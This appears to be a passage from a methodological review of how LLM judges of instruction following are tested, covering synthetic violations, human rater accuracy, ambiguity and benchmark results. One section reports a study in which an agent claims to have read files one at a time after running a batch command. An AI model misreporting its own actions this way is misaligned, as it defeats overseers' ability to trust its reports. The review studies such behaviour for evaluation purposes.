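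A tester can also create a violation by changing the instruction instead of the response. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the VIFBench test set this way in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*. They composed writing instructions from two to ten constraints, including word counts, keywords, topic and tone. They generated and checked responses until one complied, then changed the instruction so that the response violated it. For instance, a 150-word response satisfies "at most 150 words" but violates "at most 140 words". VIFBench has 391 compliant cases and 429 violating ones, and its labels identify the broken constraints.

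### Rewriting a response to a target level

The methods above produce two classes of response. For a graded test, testers can ask a model for each degree of violation separately.

*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) defines six levels of damage. The damage affects meaning, not compliance with an instruction, because the levels were designed to test automatic measures of text quality, such as those used for translations. The table shows the levels for answers to questions, with invented examples based on the sentence "The Eiffel Tower opened in Paris in 1889."

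| Level | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Paraphrase | Paris's Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. |
| 1 | Simplify or generalize slightly | The Eiffel Tower opened in Paris in the late 1880s. |
| 2 | Leave out a detail | The Eiffel Tower opened in Paris. |
| 3 | Make a minor factual error | The Eiffel Tower opened in Paris in 1892. |
| 4 | Make a major factual error | The Louvre opened in Paris in 1889. |
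| 5 | Get everything wrong | The Louvre opened in Rome in 1950. |

For summaries, the levels specify what share of the original facts to keep, from 100% at level 0 to none at level 5. The model had to keep the grammar perfect and the length within 10% of the original, so neither should reveal the level. The translation prompt has weaker controls. At level 1 it requires a visible technical error, such as a spelling mistake, so damaged translations can also be less fluent.

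The levels are ordered, but the steps between them may not be equal. Level 2 omits something true and level 3 adds something false, and there is no evidence that this step is as large as the one from level 4 to level 5. Testers can therefore use such levels to check whether a judge's scores fall in the right order, but not whether they fall by the right amount.

*Judge Reliability Harness*, by Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, describes software with an "ordinal" mode that targets scores instead of levels of damage. The mode tries to produce a response for every score on a rubric. A model sees examples that have the target score and writes a new response, which a second model scores. If the score misses the target, the first model tries again at a higher temperature, a setting that makes its output more varied. The software also measures how similar the new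 response is to existing ones.

The team tried this on school essays scored from 1 to 6. GPT-4o mini did the writing and Gemini 3 Pro did the checking. An essay score combines several qualities, so rewriting an essay from a 5 to a 3 may worsen its argument, organisation and grammar at once. If a judge lowers the score, the tester cannot tell which change caused the drop. A rubric for testing instruction following would have to cover only compliance.

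The software also makes irrelevant edits that can serve as controls. It can change blank lines and spacing, paraphrase a response, or make it longer or shorter while keeping the content.

### Three meanings of degree

A "worse" violation can mean that a response breaks more constraints, that it breaks one constraint by a wider margin, or that the breach matters more.

Researchers most often measure severity by counting the constraints a response breaks. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), "graded severity" is the share of a proposal's hard constraints that a judge marks as unsatisfied. If a proposal breaks two of eight, its severity is 0.25, whether it breaks them slightly or completely.

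The margin applies to a single constraint. Purpura and colleagues measured it with code checks that return a value from 0 for complete failure to 1 for perfect compliance. For example, a response that includes six of ten required keywords might get 0.6. Such a scale is harder to define for tone, because there is no agreed way to measure qualities such as cheerfulness.

The guidelines in CompliBench require agents to end calls politely and to direct callers who express suicidal intent to emergency help. Breaking either counts as one violation, although breaking the second matters more because someone could die.

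The three meanings can rank the same responses differently. For example, three responses might answer the earlier instruction to explain the blue sky to a child in at most 30 words. The first has 31 words, is slightly flat and leaves out "sunlight", so it breaks the most constraints. The second is perfect except that it has 300 words, so it breaks one constraint by the widest margin. The third contains an obscene joke, which a parent would probably mind most.

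None of the datasets described here labels importance separately, so they cannot show whether a judge is wrong to score one serious breach lower than two trivial ones. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish hard constraints from soft ones. Eigler and colleagues' levels do not isolate importance, since a higher level can bring a different kind of error as well as a more important one.

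### Checking that a violation is real

A model asked to write a response that violates an instruction may fail to do so. Researchers check for this in different ways, and their figures are not directly comparable.

| Source | Dataset or tool | Main check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | IF-RewardBench | Two people reviewed each ranked pair | Kept 71.2% of pairs |
| Ghazarian and colleagues | TOD-ProcBench | People reviewed the altered replies | 87% were real violations |
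| Yang and colleagues | CompliBench | A person rechecked samples of 100 verdicts from each of three checking models | Agreed with 84%, 95% and 97% |
| Dev and colleagues | Judge Reliability Harness | People reviewed edited transcripts of AI agents | Changed 14 of 16 meant to break the rubric |

The pipeline for TOD-ProcBench produced 2,288 altered replies, after sending 307 of them back for another attempt. People confirmed 87% of the replies (1,982) as violations. The team kept only those and added the same number of compliant replies. Chen and colleagues' annotators confirmed a similar share of planted overclaims. In both cases, people did not confirm about one in seven of the planted violations that had passed the automatic checks.

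The automatic check in TOD-ProcBench can wrongly label a compliant reply as a violation. A new reply that does not entail the original says something different, but it can still obey the rule. For example, an agent might ask for the order number before the email address when the rule requires both in any order.

The 84% figure for CompliBench is harder to interpret. It is the accuracy of a "compliance judge", a model that checked whether an altered reply broke the original guideline. Yang and colleagues wanted hard-to-detect violations, so they kept an alteration only if this model missed the violation. Another model, which agreed with the human expert 97% of the time, had to confirm that the agent's behaviour had changed.

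A judge also reports no violation when there isn't one, so keeping the cases where it reports none can raise the share of false violations. Suppose 90 of 100 alterations cause real violations and 10 are harmless. If the compliance judge catches 80% of the real violations, it misses 18, and it correctly finds nothing wrong with the 10 harmless alterations. The builders keep all 28, so the share of false violations rises from 10% to 36%. These numbers are invented, and the actual share should be lower because alterations must be incompatible with the original. But neither the 84% nor the other two figures measure the share of CompliBench's violations that are real. The 95% is for a model that checked whether each reply followed its assigned guideline, altered or not.

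The label in one published case is debatable. Under the original guideline, if a caller reports a damaged mobility aid and wants compensation, the agent should transfer the caller "to a human agent or claims workflow". A caller reports a damaged wheelchair, and the automated agent starts taking down the claim itself. The reply is labeled a violation because no transfer took place. GPT-5, acting as the judge, accepted the reply on the grounds that a claims workflow had begun. Yang and colleagues count this as the judge's error, but the guideline's wording allows GPT-5's reading.

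Keeping only violations that a model detects can remove the ones most useful for finding a judge's weaknesses. In the Judge Reliability Harness experiments, Gemini 3 Pro had to confirm that an edited response had its intended label. This removes failed edits, but it can also remove real violations that Gemini 3 Pro overlooks. The remaining test therefore partly measures how well other judges agree with Gemini 3 Pro.

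Human review is therefore hard to avoid, especially for complicated material. In simple responses, Dev and colleagues found nothing to correct, though they started from only ten responses per benchmark. For transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks, reviewers changed 14 of the 16 that were supposed to break the rubric and only 2 of the 16 that were supposed to satisfy it. The team attributes the difference mainly to the safety guardrails of GPT-4o, the model that made the edits. The tasks came from a benchmark of harmful requests, so the guardrails probably interfered less with edits towards acceptable behaviour.

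Eigler and colleagues checked their damage levels indirectly. They ranked automatic quality measures by how well each followed the damage levels, then by how well each followed human ratings, and correlated the two rankings. The correlation reached 0.96 for questions in Czech when Qwen 3 30B wrote the damaged answers. For summaries, it was as high as 0.83 with Qwen 3 30B but only 0.04 with Llama 3.3 70B. A high correlation suggests that the levels are useful overall, but it does not show that any particular text has the damage its label indicates.

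They also warn against using the same model to write the test and to judge it. A model may overlook the same problems in both roles, so its agreement with the labels would be weak evidence that it judges accurately. Using a related model reduces this risk but may not remove it.

### Clues and blatant violations

Even if every violation is real, a judge may be able to guess the labels from the style of the responses. In TOD-ProcBench, people wrote all the compliant replies and a model wrote all the violating ones. In the example of the missing order, the human reply has 16 words and no capital letters, while the violating reply has 40 words and normal capitals. A judge trained on such pairs could learn to distinguish human writing from model writing and ignore the rules. This is less of a risk for a judge that has not seen the labels, and the best one in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was right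 in only 76% of cases.

A tester can reduce this problem by having the same model rewrite the compliant replies without changing their content, as Eigler and colleagues do at level 0. Both groups then share the model's habits of punctuation and phrasing. Wen and colleagues report that length did not explain their rankings. VIFBench avoids clues in the response by altering the instruction, though the altered instruction could also contain a clue, such as an odd word limit.

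Testers can look for remaining clues with a surface predictor like those Chen and colleagues trained. If it identifies the violations without the instruction as input, the test set still contains clues that need to be removed.

Violations can also be too blatant. The Judge Reliability Harness has a mode that rewrites a response so that it "clearly violates the rubric". This helps find a judge that does not work at all, but it does little to distinguish good judges from excellent ones, because both would catch nearly every violation. If every violation is as subtle as possible, people may disagree about whether the response complied. A test with violations ranging from blatant to subtle can show how subtle they must be before a judge starts to miss them.

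### A worked ladder

The following example combines these precautions in a small graded test. The instruction is:

> Tell tenants that the water will be off on Thursday from 9 to 12 while a plumber replaces a valve. Write numbers as words, say when the water will be back, advise tenants to store some beforehand, and do not name any individual.

It has four constraints, on numbers, the return time, storing water and names. None of them concerns length or tone, so a response can break all four without changing either. Version 0 satisfies them all:

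> The water will be off on Thursday from nine o'clock while a plumber replaces an old valve. It should be back by noon. Please fill a few jugs on Wednesday night, and call the office with any questions.

Each later version keeps the previous changes and adds one more. Every substitution has as many words as the phrase it replaces.

| Version | New substitution | Constraints broken | Words changed in total |
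|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | "nine" becomes "9" | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | "be back by noon" becomes "taste better after that" | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | "fill a few jugs" becomes "close all your taps" | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | "the office" becomes "Denise Harris" | 4 | 11 |
| Control | Only irrelevant changes | 0 | 11 |

Version 4 reads:

> The water will be off on Thursday from 9 o'clock while a plumber replaces an old valve. It should taste better after that. Please close all your taps on Wednesday night, and call Denise Harris with any questions.

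The control changes just as many words but still satisfies every constraint:

> The water will be off on Thursday from nine o'clock as a plumber is changing a valve. We expect it back by noon. Please fill some large pans on Wednesday night, and call the office with any concerns.

All six texts have 38 words and the same plain style. If a judge's scores follow the number of violations, they should fall at each step from version 0 to version 4, and the control should score the same as version 0. If the control scores lower than version 0, the judge is reacting to something other than the constraints.

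Code can check the word counts and the numeral. People should check the other constraints without knowing which version they are reading. They might also object to the claim about taste, which the instruction does not support. A judge that gives an overall score could mark version 2 down for that claim without noticing that the return time is missing. Asking the judge for a verdict on each constraint would show whether it noticed.

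This ladder always introduces the numeral first and the name last, so a judge that notices only names would give versions 0 to 3 the same score and version 4 a lower one. A tester can separate the constraints by combining the four substitutions in every possible way, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions. Wen and colleagues' rule ranks 65 of the 120 possible pairs. It does not, for example, rank a version that breaks only the constraint on numbers against one that breaks only the constraint on names.

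Testing the margin of a violation requires a different ladder, in which only one constraint changes. For the return time, the notice could replace "be back by noon" with "be back around lunchtime", "be back that day" or "be back before long". Each phrase has four words and is vaguer than the one before it. People would have to decide which phrase is the first to violate the instruction, since "around lunchtime" may be good enough.

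Testing whether a judge's scores reflect how much each breach matters requires another kind of label. A checklist score falls by a quarter whether the response names Denise Harris, which could expose her to angry calls, or writes "9", which harms nobody. A tester could ask tenants and building managers to rank the four breaches by importance, then compare their ranking with the judge's scores for the four versions that each contain only one breach.

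## How well people detect violations

People decide most reference labels, so their mistakes limit what a test of judges can show. To measure how accurate people are, Wen and colleagues recruited annotators and inspectors who had not worked on IF-RewardBench. This group followed the same procedure as the original annotators, and its labels were scored against the reference labels in the same way as a judge's.

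| Type of instruction | F1, satisfied constraints | Violation F1 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 0.926 | 0.782 | 0.789 |
| Conversation of several turns | 0.927 | 0.710 | 0.714 |
| Request with a developer's standing instructions | 0.917 | 0.739 | 0.761 |
| Average | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |

In this dataset, 74.6% of the constraints are satisfied, so F1 scores of 0.923 and 0.744 correspond to catching about 68% of the violations and wrongly flagging about 5% of the satisfied constraints. The conversion is rough because Wen and colleagues averaged the scores over instructions instead of pooling all the verdicts.

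These people worked under good conditions. They had a checklist of constraints, and the team had already removed instructions that were ambiguous or needed specialist knowledge. Under the strict written guideline, any omission or error made a constraint "Not Followed". People who have to find the constraints themselves would probably miss more violations.

However, some of the mismatches may not be the second group's mistakes, because most of the reference labels are other people's verdicts and also contain errors and borderline decisions. About a quarter of the instructions (218 of 842) came from benchmarks with their own checking programs. A separate human score on these instructions would be easier to interpret, because their labels don't depend on anyone's judgment.

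The annotators who made the reference labels did not always agree either. At first, two annotators gave the same verdict on 92% of constraints, with a kappa of 0.67. After cross-checking, agreement was 95% and kappa was 0.87, but these figures measure the annotators' agreement with the final labels, and the annotators could see the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them. The first kappa is therefore the better guide to how well people agree when they work alone.

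The share of violations also seems to have changed. If both raters flag violations equally often, 92% agreement with a kappa of 0.67 implies that they marked about 86% of constraints as satisfied, while 95% agreement with a kappa of 0.87 implies about 74%. This drop is plausible because cross-checking covered only responses that appeared in a ranked pair, which excluded instructions where every response was perfect. If the share had stayed at 86%, 95% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.79, so part of the rise to 0.87 probably comes from the larger share of violations.

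### Why violations are harder to find

Much of the gap between the two F1 scores arises because the dataset has more satisfied constraints than violated ones. Someone who judged 85% of each group correctly would score 0.89 on satisfied constraints and 0.74 on violated ones. The second score is lower because the many satisfied constraints produce enough false alarms to reduce precision on violations.

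The remaining gap suggests that people are less accurate when a response violates a constraint than when it complies. One likely reason is that a violation can be a single word in a long response, so a rater who skims will miss it and mark the constraint as satisfied. Skimming still gives the correct verdict when the response complied, which is about three times in four here. A rater has to misread the response or the constraint to raise a false alarm, and that probably happens less often than overlooking a violation.

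Detection also depends on how much effort checking takes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in responses from models of that time. The workers' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.94 for refusals, which are obvious at a glance, and 0.64 for factual errors, which may take a search to confirm.

### Tone and first impressions

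Hosking and colleagues also found that one fault could affect verdicts on another. As an attention check, they sometimes showed workers a response the model had written for a different prompt. The workers correctly marked these responses as less relevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Neither fault depends on the prompt, and the guidelines told workers to judge facts in absolute terms. The researchers suspect that people quickly form an impression of a response, which then affects their other verdicts. The workers did not make this mistake when judging formatting, which included any length requirements in the prompt.

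In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Because tone might change the real number of errors, the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and fewer places where a response misrepresented information from the request. They missed more of both when the response sounded assertive.

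If a response must "use only the facts in this report" but confidently adds a claim that the report doesn't contain, people may accept the claim because of the tone. But the study found no significant effect of assertiveness for formatting and length requirements. The researchers made the expert labels themselves, so the labels are not a fully independent standard.

Overall ratings may hide errors that people have noticed. Hosking and colleagues had a separate group rate each response from 1 to 5, then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresented information lowered it much less. Overall ratings also correlated strongly with assertiveness (0.68), though this may be because good responses sound more confident. Simple features such as length can also predict many human votes. A developer who wants to know whether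 people noticed a violation should therefore ask them about that constraint directly.

### Judging a procedure from text alone

Even a careful reader can't find a violation if the evidence isn't in the text. *The Compliance Gap*, published in May 2026, studied instructions about procedure, such as opening 50 files one at a time. An agent can run a single batch command instead and still write that it read each file individually, so a reader would need the log of its commands to find the violation.

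Ten volunteers without special expertise classified 29 matched pairs of sessions as genuine compliance, partial compliance or false compliance. They saw the agent's text but not the logs. One volunteer knew about the agent's use of tools, so the main results cover the other nine. Their agreement was very low, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.130, or 0.074 with the tenth volunteer included. The agent had complied in 15 of the 29 pairs, and the majority vote identified none of them.

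In those 15 errors, the volunteers failed to recognize compliance rather than missing violations. They may have been guessing, or they may have suspected every session. If nine people choose at random among three categories, at least five of them will pick "compliant" for about one item in seven. Such a group would identify about two of the 15 on average, and none about one time in ten, so guessing could explain why the volunteers identified none.

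Language models did little better with the same text. Six models averaged between 40% and 53% on the 29 items in a preliminary test, and the best result was 60%. Always answering "compliant" would be correct for 15 of the 29 items, or 52%, so these results are weak evidence that the models found useful clues. The paper compares the results with 33%, the expected score for random guessing among three categories. Scoring from the logs was at least 95% accurate, although that figure is for an easier choice between two categories.

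The paper also gives a proof that no reader of the text, human or model, can recover the hidden behaviour. Let Y be the text and B the agent's behaviour. The proof is about the difference between the behaviour and what the text would lead one to expect:

> D = B − E[B | Y]

If D is statistically independent of Y, then nothing calculated from Y contains information about D. This is close to true by definition, since D is the part of the behaviour that the text does not predict. The proof does not show that this part is large. For example, the benchmark's files contain planted errors, and an agent that skipped the files might fail to mention them. A reader who knew about the errors could use the omission as a clue that the agent had skipped the files.

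The experiment is therefore a poor measure of the volunteers' judgement, because they lacked the information they needed. A fairer test would give the same people the logs. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, three paid annotators received the user's instruction and the agent's full execution log. They had to judge only the actions in the log, and their majority vote became the label. The full log supplies the missing information, but reading a long one takes sustained attention, so people can still overlook a violation.

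### Errors and ambiguous instructions

Two people can disagree about whether a reply violates an instruction without either being wrong. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, IBM researchers Zhou and Shbita (2026) call a task ill-defined if its goals, constraints or criteria are so vague or subjective that no fixed standard determines success. They count complex instruction following as such a task. One of their examples is a checklist from the benchmark ComplexBench, with questions about whether a reply has at least 500 characters and whether it is logically consistent throughout. Anyone can answer the first question by counting, but two careful readers may answer the second differently.

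As the example shows, the ill-defined part is usually an individual constraint rather than the whole task. In line with this, Zhou and Shbita recommend using code to check any constraint that has a clear rule and recording which method produced each verdict. Readers can then at least tell whether a low score might come from a dispute about what a constraint means.

A high failure rate does not show that an instruction is ambiguous. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of an exact length, phrasing the requirement in different ways. Across nine models, 54.9% of answers complied with "Answer using exactly N words", but only 33.8% complied with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". The study also found that people can agree unanimously on what such an instruction means even when models behave very differently. To detect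 ambiguity, a tester can ask several people what the instruction requires before showing them any responses.

A length requirement without the word "exactly" is ambiguous. Wen and colleagues instruct judges to accept any length from 90% to 110% of the target. A 92-word response to "write 100 words" passes under that rule but fails under an exact count. Either rule is defensible, but a judge and a person who use different ones will disagree about such a response even when each applies their rule correctly.

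Conditional instructions cause a similar problem. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), a person reviewed 100 checks that a model had written for constraints. The reviewer found 81 faithful to the constraint, 11 unclear and 8 wrong. The most common problem involved instructions such as "always deliver tool calls using XML tags". A person would say that an agent that makes no tool calls has not broken this rule, but the generated checks often required at least one call.

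Strictness can also cause disagreement. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) used a model to check 200 outputs for formatting and structural violations, prompting it to give strict and conservative verdicts. A manual review found no clear violations. The model had mostly objected to underspecified matters, such as whether a response was concise. The paper treats these objections as overcautious. They may be, but some of the disagreement may come from differences between the model's instructions and the reviewers'.

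Ordinary rating forms can't separate ambiguity from error. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe what happens between a person's considered view and the recorded verdict:

> O = F(Eθ*)

θ* gives the shares of people who, after careful thought, would accept only "satisfied", only "violated", or either verdict. E describes careless mistakes. F describes how people choose when they would accept either verdict but the form allows only one. O is the result the tester sees.

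Suppose 100 people rate a response against the constraint "keep it brief". Twenty would accept only "satisfied", 20 would accept only "violated", and 60 would accept either. Nobody answers carelessly, but the form allows only one answer, and 50 of the 60 choose "satisfied". The tester sees a 70–30 split and records "satisfied" as the correct label. A judge that answers "violated" gets no credit, although 80 of the 100 people would accept its answer. The same split could arise on a clear constraint if 30 people were careless.

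Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every verdict they consider reasonable. In their experiment, five commercial models judged whether online comments were toxic. The judge that ranked best under the usual methods performed 34% worse than the one the researchers selected after accounting for ambiguity. People disagree more about toxicity than about whether a text meets a word limit or includes a required keyword, so the loss would probably be smaller for many constraints, though it might be just as large for tone and style.

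### Is it enough to agree as often as people do?

Developers often argue that a judge is good enough if it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. *CIFE* (2025), a benchmark of coding instructions, reports a similar comparison. Two professional developers checked the quality of its constraints, and their agreement was 0.86. Agreement between people and a language model was 0.84, which the paper describes as close alignment.

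The argument has some force. If two trained people disagree about whether a tone is cheerful, a judge can't agree with both. But the comparison measures accuracy only if people and the judge make different mistakes.

Suppose responses violate 25 of 100 constraints, ten of them subtly. Two people both miss the ten subtle violations and catch the other 15. Each also raises five false alarms, all on different constraints, so they agree on 90 of the 100. Two language-model judges check the same constraints, and each raises five false alarms where no one else does. The first misses the same ten violations as the people, and the second catches all 25.

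| | Agreement with each person | Violations caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 90% | 15 of 25 | 85% |
| Second judge | 80% | 25 of 25 | 95% |

A developer who requires 90% agreement would accept the first judge and reject the second. The second judge has lower agreement because it is right where both people are wrong. People and models could plausibly make the same errors, since a confident tone or a skimmed paragraph could mislead both.

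Comparing a judge's agreement with a majority vote to the agreement between two people can favour the judge, even when all errors are independent. Suppose three people are each right on 90% of yes-or-no verdicts. Any two of them agree 82% of the time, because they are either both right (0.9 × 0.9) or both wrong (0.1 × 0.1). Their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. A judge that is right 85% of the time agrees with that vote on 83% of cases, so it appears to match the people even though it makes 50% more mistakes than each of them. A fair comparison would also measure each person against a majority vote of the others.

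Low human agreement makes the standard even easier for a judge to meet. The volunteers in *The Compliance Gap* agreed so little that a judge could match them while doing little better than guessing.

Code can check some constraints without relying on people or model judges. A tester can have people and the judge check the same constraints without seeing the code's results, then count the violations that both miss. If people miss 30% of violations and the judge misses 20%, both would miss about 6% if their errors were independent. A much larger overlap would suggest that people and the judge share a weakness, or that some violations are hard for everyone. In either case, the judge's agreement with people would overstate its accuracy.

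Programs that check whether instructions were followed need checking too. *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, compared its programs' verdicts on 100 cases with those of a person who had not seen them. They agreed on 92. The person accepted all 53 cases that the programs had passed, but also accepted eight of the 47 that they had failed. Some of the disputed cases involved an instruction to "use bullet format" that gave no minimum number of bullets. In another, the program's word list lacked some valid connectives.

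The paper treats all eight as program errors and reports a false negative rate of 8%. The eight make up 17% of the programs' 47 failing verdicts, a figure more relevant to a test of how well people or judges find violations. If a tester had taken the programs as correct, the person would have appeared to miss eight violations, even though at least some were not violations. Reading the disputed cases can show whether the person overlooked something, the program has a bug, or the instruction allows both verdicts.

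Zhou and Shbita showed how little even a correct program checks by testing a mock model that answered every IFEval prompt with a fixed string such as "AAA". The mock model scored 17.55, close to the 19.72 of the early language model GPT-2, because the string happened to meet some formatting rules. Researchers can therefore use a program to find out whether people miss a broken word limit or a forbidden letter, but not whether they miss a patronizing tone or an explanation that a child would not understand.

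## Judges tested on ordinary model responses

In most studies of ordinary responses, which models wrote while trying to follow the instruction, judges seldom rejected compliant responses but missed many violations. In *SEQUOR*, where models broke constraints on purpose, judges were better at recognizing violations than compliance.

### Satisfied and violated constraints

Like Lee and colleagues, Wen and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with reference labels on individual constraints. Their benchmark, IF-RewardBench, has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses. Fourteen general-purpose language models acted as judges. Each read an instruction, a response and the full checklist of constraints, then gave a yes-or-no verdict on each constraint.

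The table shows eight of them. The last two columns are rough estimates, calculated the same way as the earlier estimates for people. False alarms are the share of satisfied constraints that the judge flagged as violated.

| Judge | F1, satisfied constraints | Violation F1 | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 60% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 59% | 6% |
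| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 54% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 54% | 8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 43% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 37% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.751 | 0.297 | 31% | 26% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 17% | 7% |

Most of these judges score similarly on satisfied constraints. Gemini 3 Pro is only 0.07 ahead of Qwen-2.5-72B there, but 0.43 ahead on violations. A judge that passed everything would score about 0.85 on satisfied constraints, slightly more than Qwen-2.5-72B did. Apart from Llama 3.1 8B, the judges raised false alarms at similar rates, so they differed mainly in how many violations they missed.

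Llama 3.1 8B flagged about 31% of the violated constraints and 26% of the satisfied ones, so its verdict hardly depended on whether the response had complied. Its violation F1 is higher than Qwen-2.5-72B's, but that doesn't make it a better judge.

Gemini 3 Pro raised false alarms about as often as the people in Wen and colleagues' comparison group, but it caught about 60% of violations, compared with 68% for the people. Most of the labels came from other people working under the same guidelines, which may partly explain the gap. All the judges in the table came out in 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

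### Ranking responses

Developers who use judges in training often need to know which of several responses followed the instruction best. Wen and colleagues ranked the responses by each judge's checklist scores and compared that ranking with the reference ranking. Gemini 3 Pro had a Kendall's tau of 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people. If there were no ties, Gemini 3 Pro would have ordered 80% of the pairs correctly and people 88%. Tau was 0.525 for GPT-5.1, 0.395 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.181 for Qwen-2.5-72B.

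Rankings were worse when judges compared two responses at a time without a checklist. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.513, DeepSeek-V3.2 0.288 and Qwen-2.5-72B 0.048. The team also tested eight reward models, which are trained specifically to score responses. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2, reached 0.133.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Skill-RM* that a newer open model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, reached a tau of 0.411 on the same task. This was well above the score of DeepSeek-V3.2, the best open model in the original test. With a more structured judging procedure, Qwen3.5-27B reached 0.524, slightly above Gemini 3 Flash's score. The team ran only its own judges and copied the other scores from Wen and colleagues, so small differences between the two sets of results may come from the set-up.

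A much better judge chose only modestly better responses in one test. Wen and colleagues took 300 new instructions from a chat service, had a model write eight responses to each, and had judges choose the best one. When judges compared responses without a checklist, GPT-5-mini's choices satisfied 85.7% of the constraints on average, about six percentage points more than Llama 3.1 8B's 79.6%. Llama 3.1 8B had a tau of 0.000 on this kind of comparison, so its choices were probably close to random. The responses already satisfied most of their constraints, which limited how much any judge could improve the result.

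### Which constraints and responses are hardest to judge

Wen and colleagues compared types of constraint using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is less sensitive than F1 to the share of violations. Judges did best on constraints about numbers and format, and worst on those about style and "situation", the team's term for constraints that depend on social context. The gap between judges and people was also largest for these last two types. Wen and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no verdicts may poorly suit such constraints and that finer scales might work better.

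Constraints were also harder for judges to check when an instruction combined them in a sequence, such as "summarize the letter, then translate the summary", or with a condition, such as "if the customer is angry, apologize first". In both cases the judge must work out what the constraint applies to before checking it.

Rankings got worse as the number of constraints grew and in conversations of four or more turns. The number of constraints may have mattered partly because the judges checked each checklist in a single pass. A judge that examined one constraint at a time might be less affected.

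Responses from stronger models were also harder to rank. Wen and colleagues think this is because those responses are better and more alike. A judge can miss two violations and still correctly rank a response that breaks four constraints below one that breaks none, but if the responses differ in only one constraint, a single mistake can tie or reverse them. The result suggests that ranking will become harder as models improve, unless judges improve too, but it does not show that judges overlook more violations in stronger models' responses.

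### Disputed cases in RubricEval

Wen and colleagues paid people to label their data, and the whole dataset cost about $15,000. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, used language models to do most of the labelling. They collected 20,685 written criteria for 4,273 instructions from existing benchmarks, and had randomly chosen open models write the responses. They then sorted the criteria in three stages:

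1. Four judges checked each response against its whole checklist. If all four agreed on a criterion, the team discarded it.
2. The four judges checked each remaining criterion separately and explained their verdicts. If they now agreed, the criterion went into the easy set with their verdict as its label.
3. For criteria still in dispute, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the explanations and gave their own verdicts. If these two agreed, the criterion went into the hard set with their verdict as its label. Otherwise the team discarded it.

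This left 2,034 easy cases and 1,452 hard ones, or about 10% and 7% of the original criteria. Pan and colleagues then tested judges on both sets, asking for an explanation before each verdict. The table gives balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. A dash means the team did not report a result.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 79.9% |
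| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | – | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.4% on the easy set to 56.0% on the hard set, which is little better than chance. Pan and colleagues warn that published scores from the many benchmarks that have used GPT-4o as a judge may be unreliable. But the hard set contains only cases on which capable judges disagreed twice, so 56.0% is not GPT-4o's accuracy in everyday use. If the hard cases are about 7% of all criteria and GPT-4o gets 44% of them wrong, they add only about three percentage points to its overall error rate.

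The selection also puts the four original judges at a disadvantage. Whenever they split, at least one was wrong, so their average accuracy on the hard cases could not exceed 75%. Each of them would probably score lower on this set than an equally good model that was not among the four.

If all four judges overlooked a violation in the first stage, they agreed that the response had complied, so RubricEval dropped the criterion. It therefore contains few of the violations that these judges all tend to miss. IF-RewardBench can include such violations because people labelled the responses whether or not any judges disagreed about them.

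o3's top score of 84.8% on the hard set also needs care, because o3 helped set the labels. It had agreed with every label in the set after reading the other judges' explanations, so its score mostly shows how often it reached the same verdict without reading them. A version of DeepSeek-R1 also helped set the labels but scored only 73.6%. By another measure, the average of the F1 scores for satisfied and violated criteria, Gemini 3 Pro was slightly ahead of o3, at 79.5% to 79.1%.

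Two people checked the labels by judging 160 cases drawn from both sets and settling their disagreements by discussion. Their judgments matched 85.0% of the labels (Cohen's kappa 0.70). In the team's preliminary tests, on 506 cases that people had labelled, the four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed. On disputed cases, the two models that settled them were right 85.4% of the time when they agreed with each other. At those rates, about 92% of the labels in the final mix of easy and hard cases would be right, which is higher than the 85.0% found in the check.

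So the labels in at least one of the sets are probably less accurate than planned, though with a sample of 160, chance could explain some of the shortfall. Pan and colleagues don't report the check separately for each set. If people agree with 85% of the hard labels, a judge that always matched people would also score about 85% on them. The difference between 83.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 84.8% for o3 would then be weak evidence of which is the better judge.

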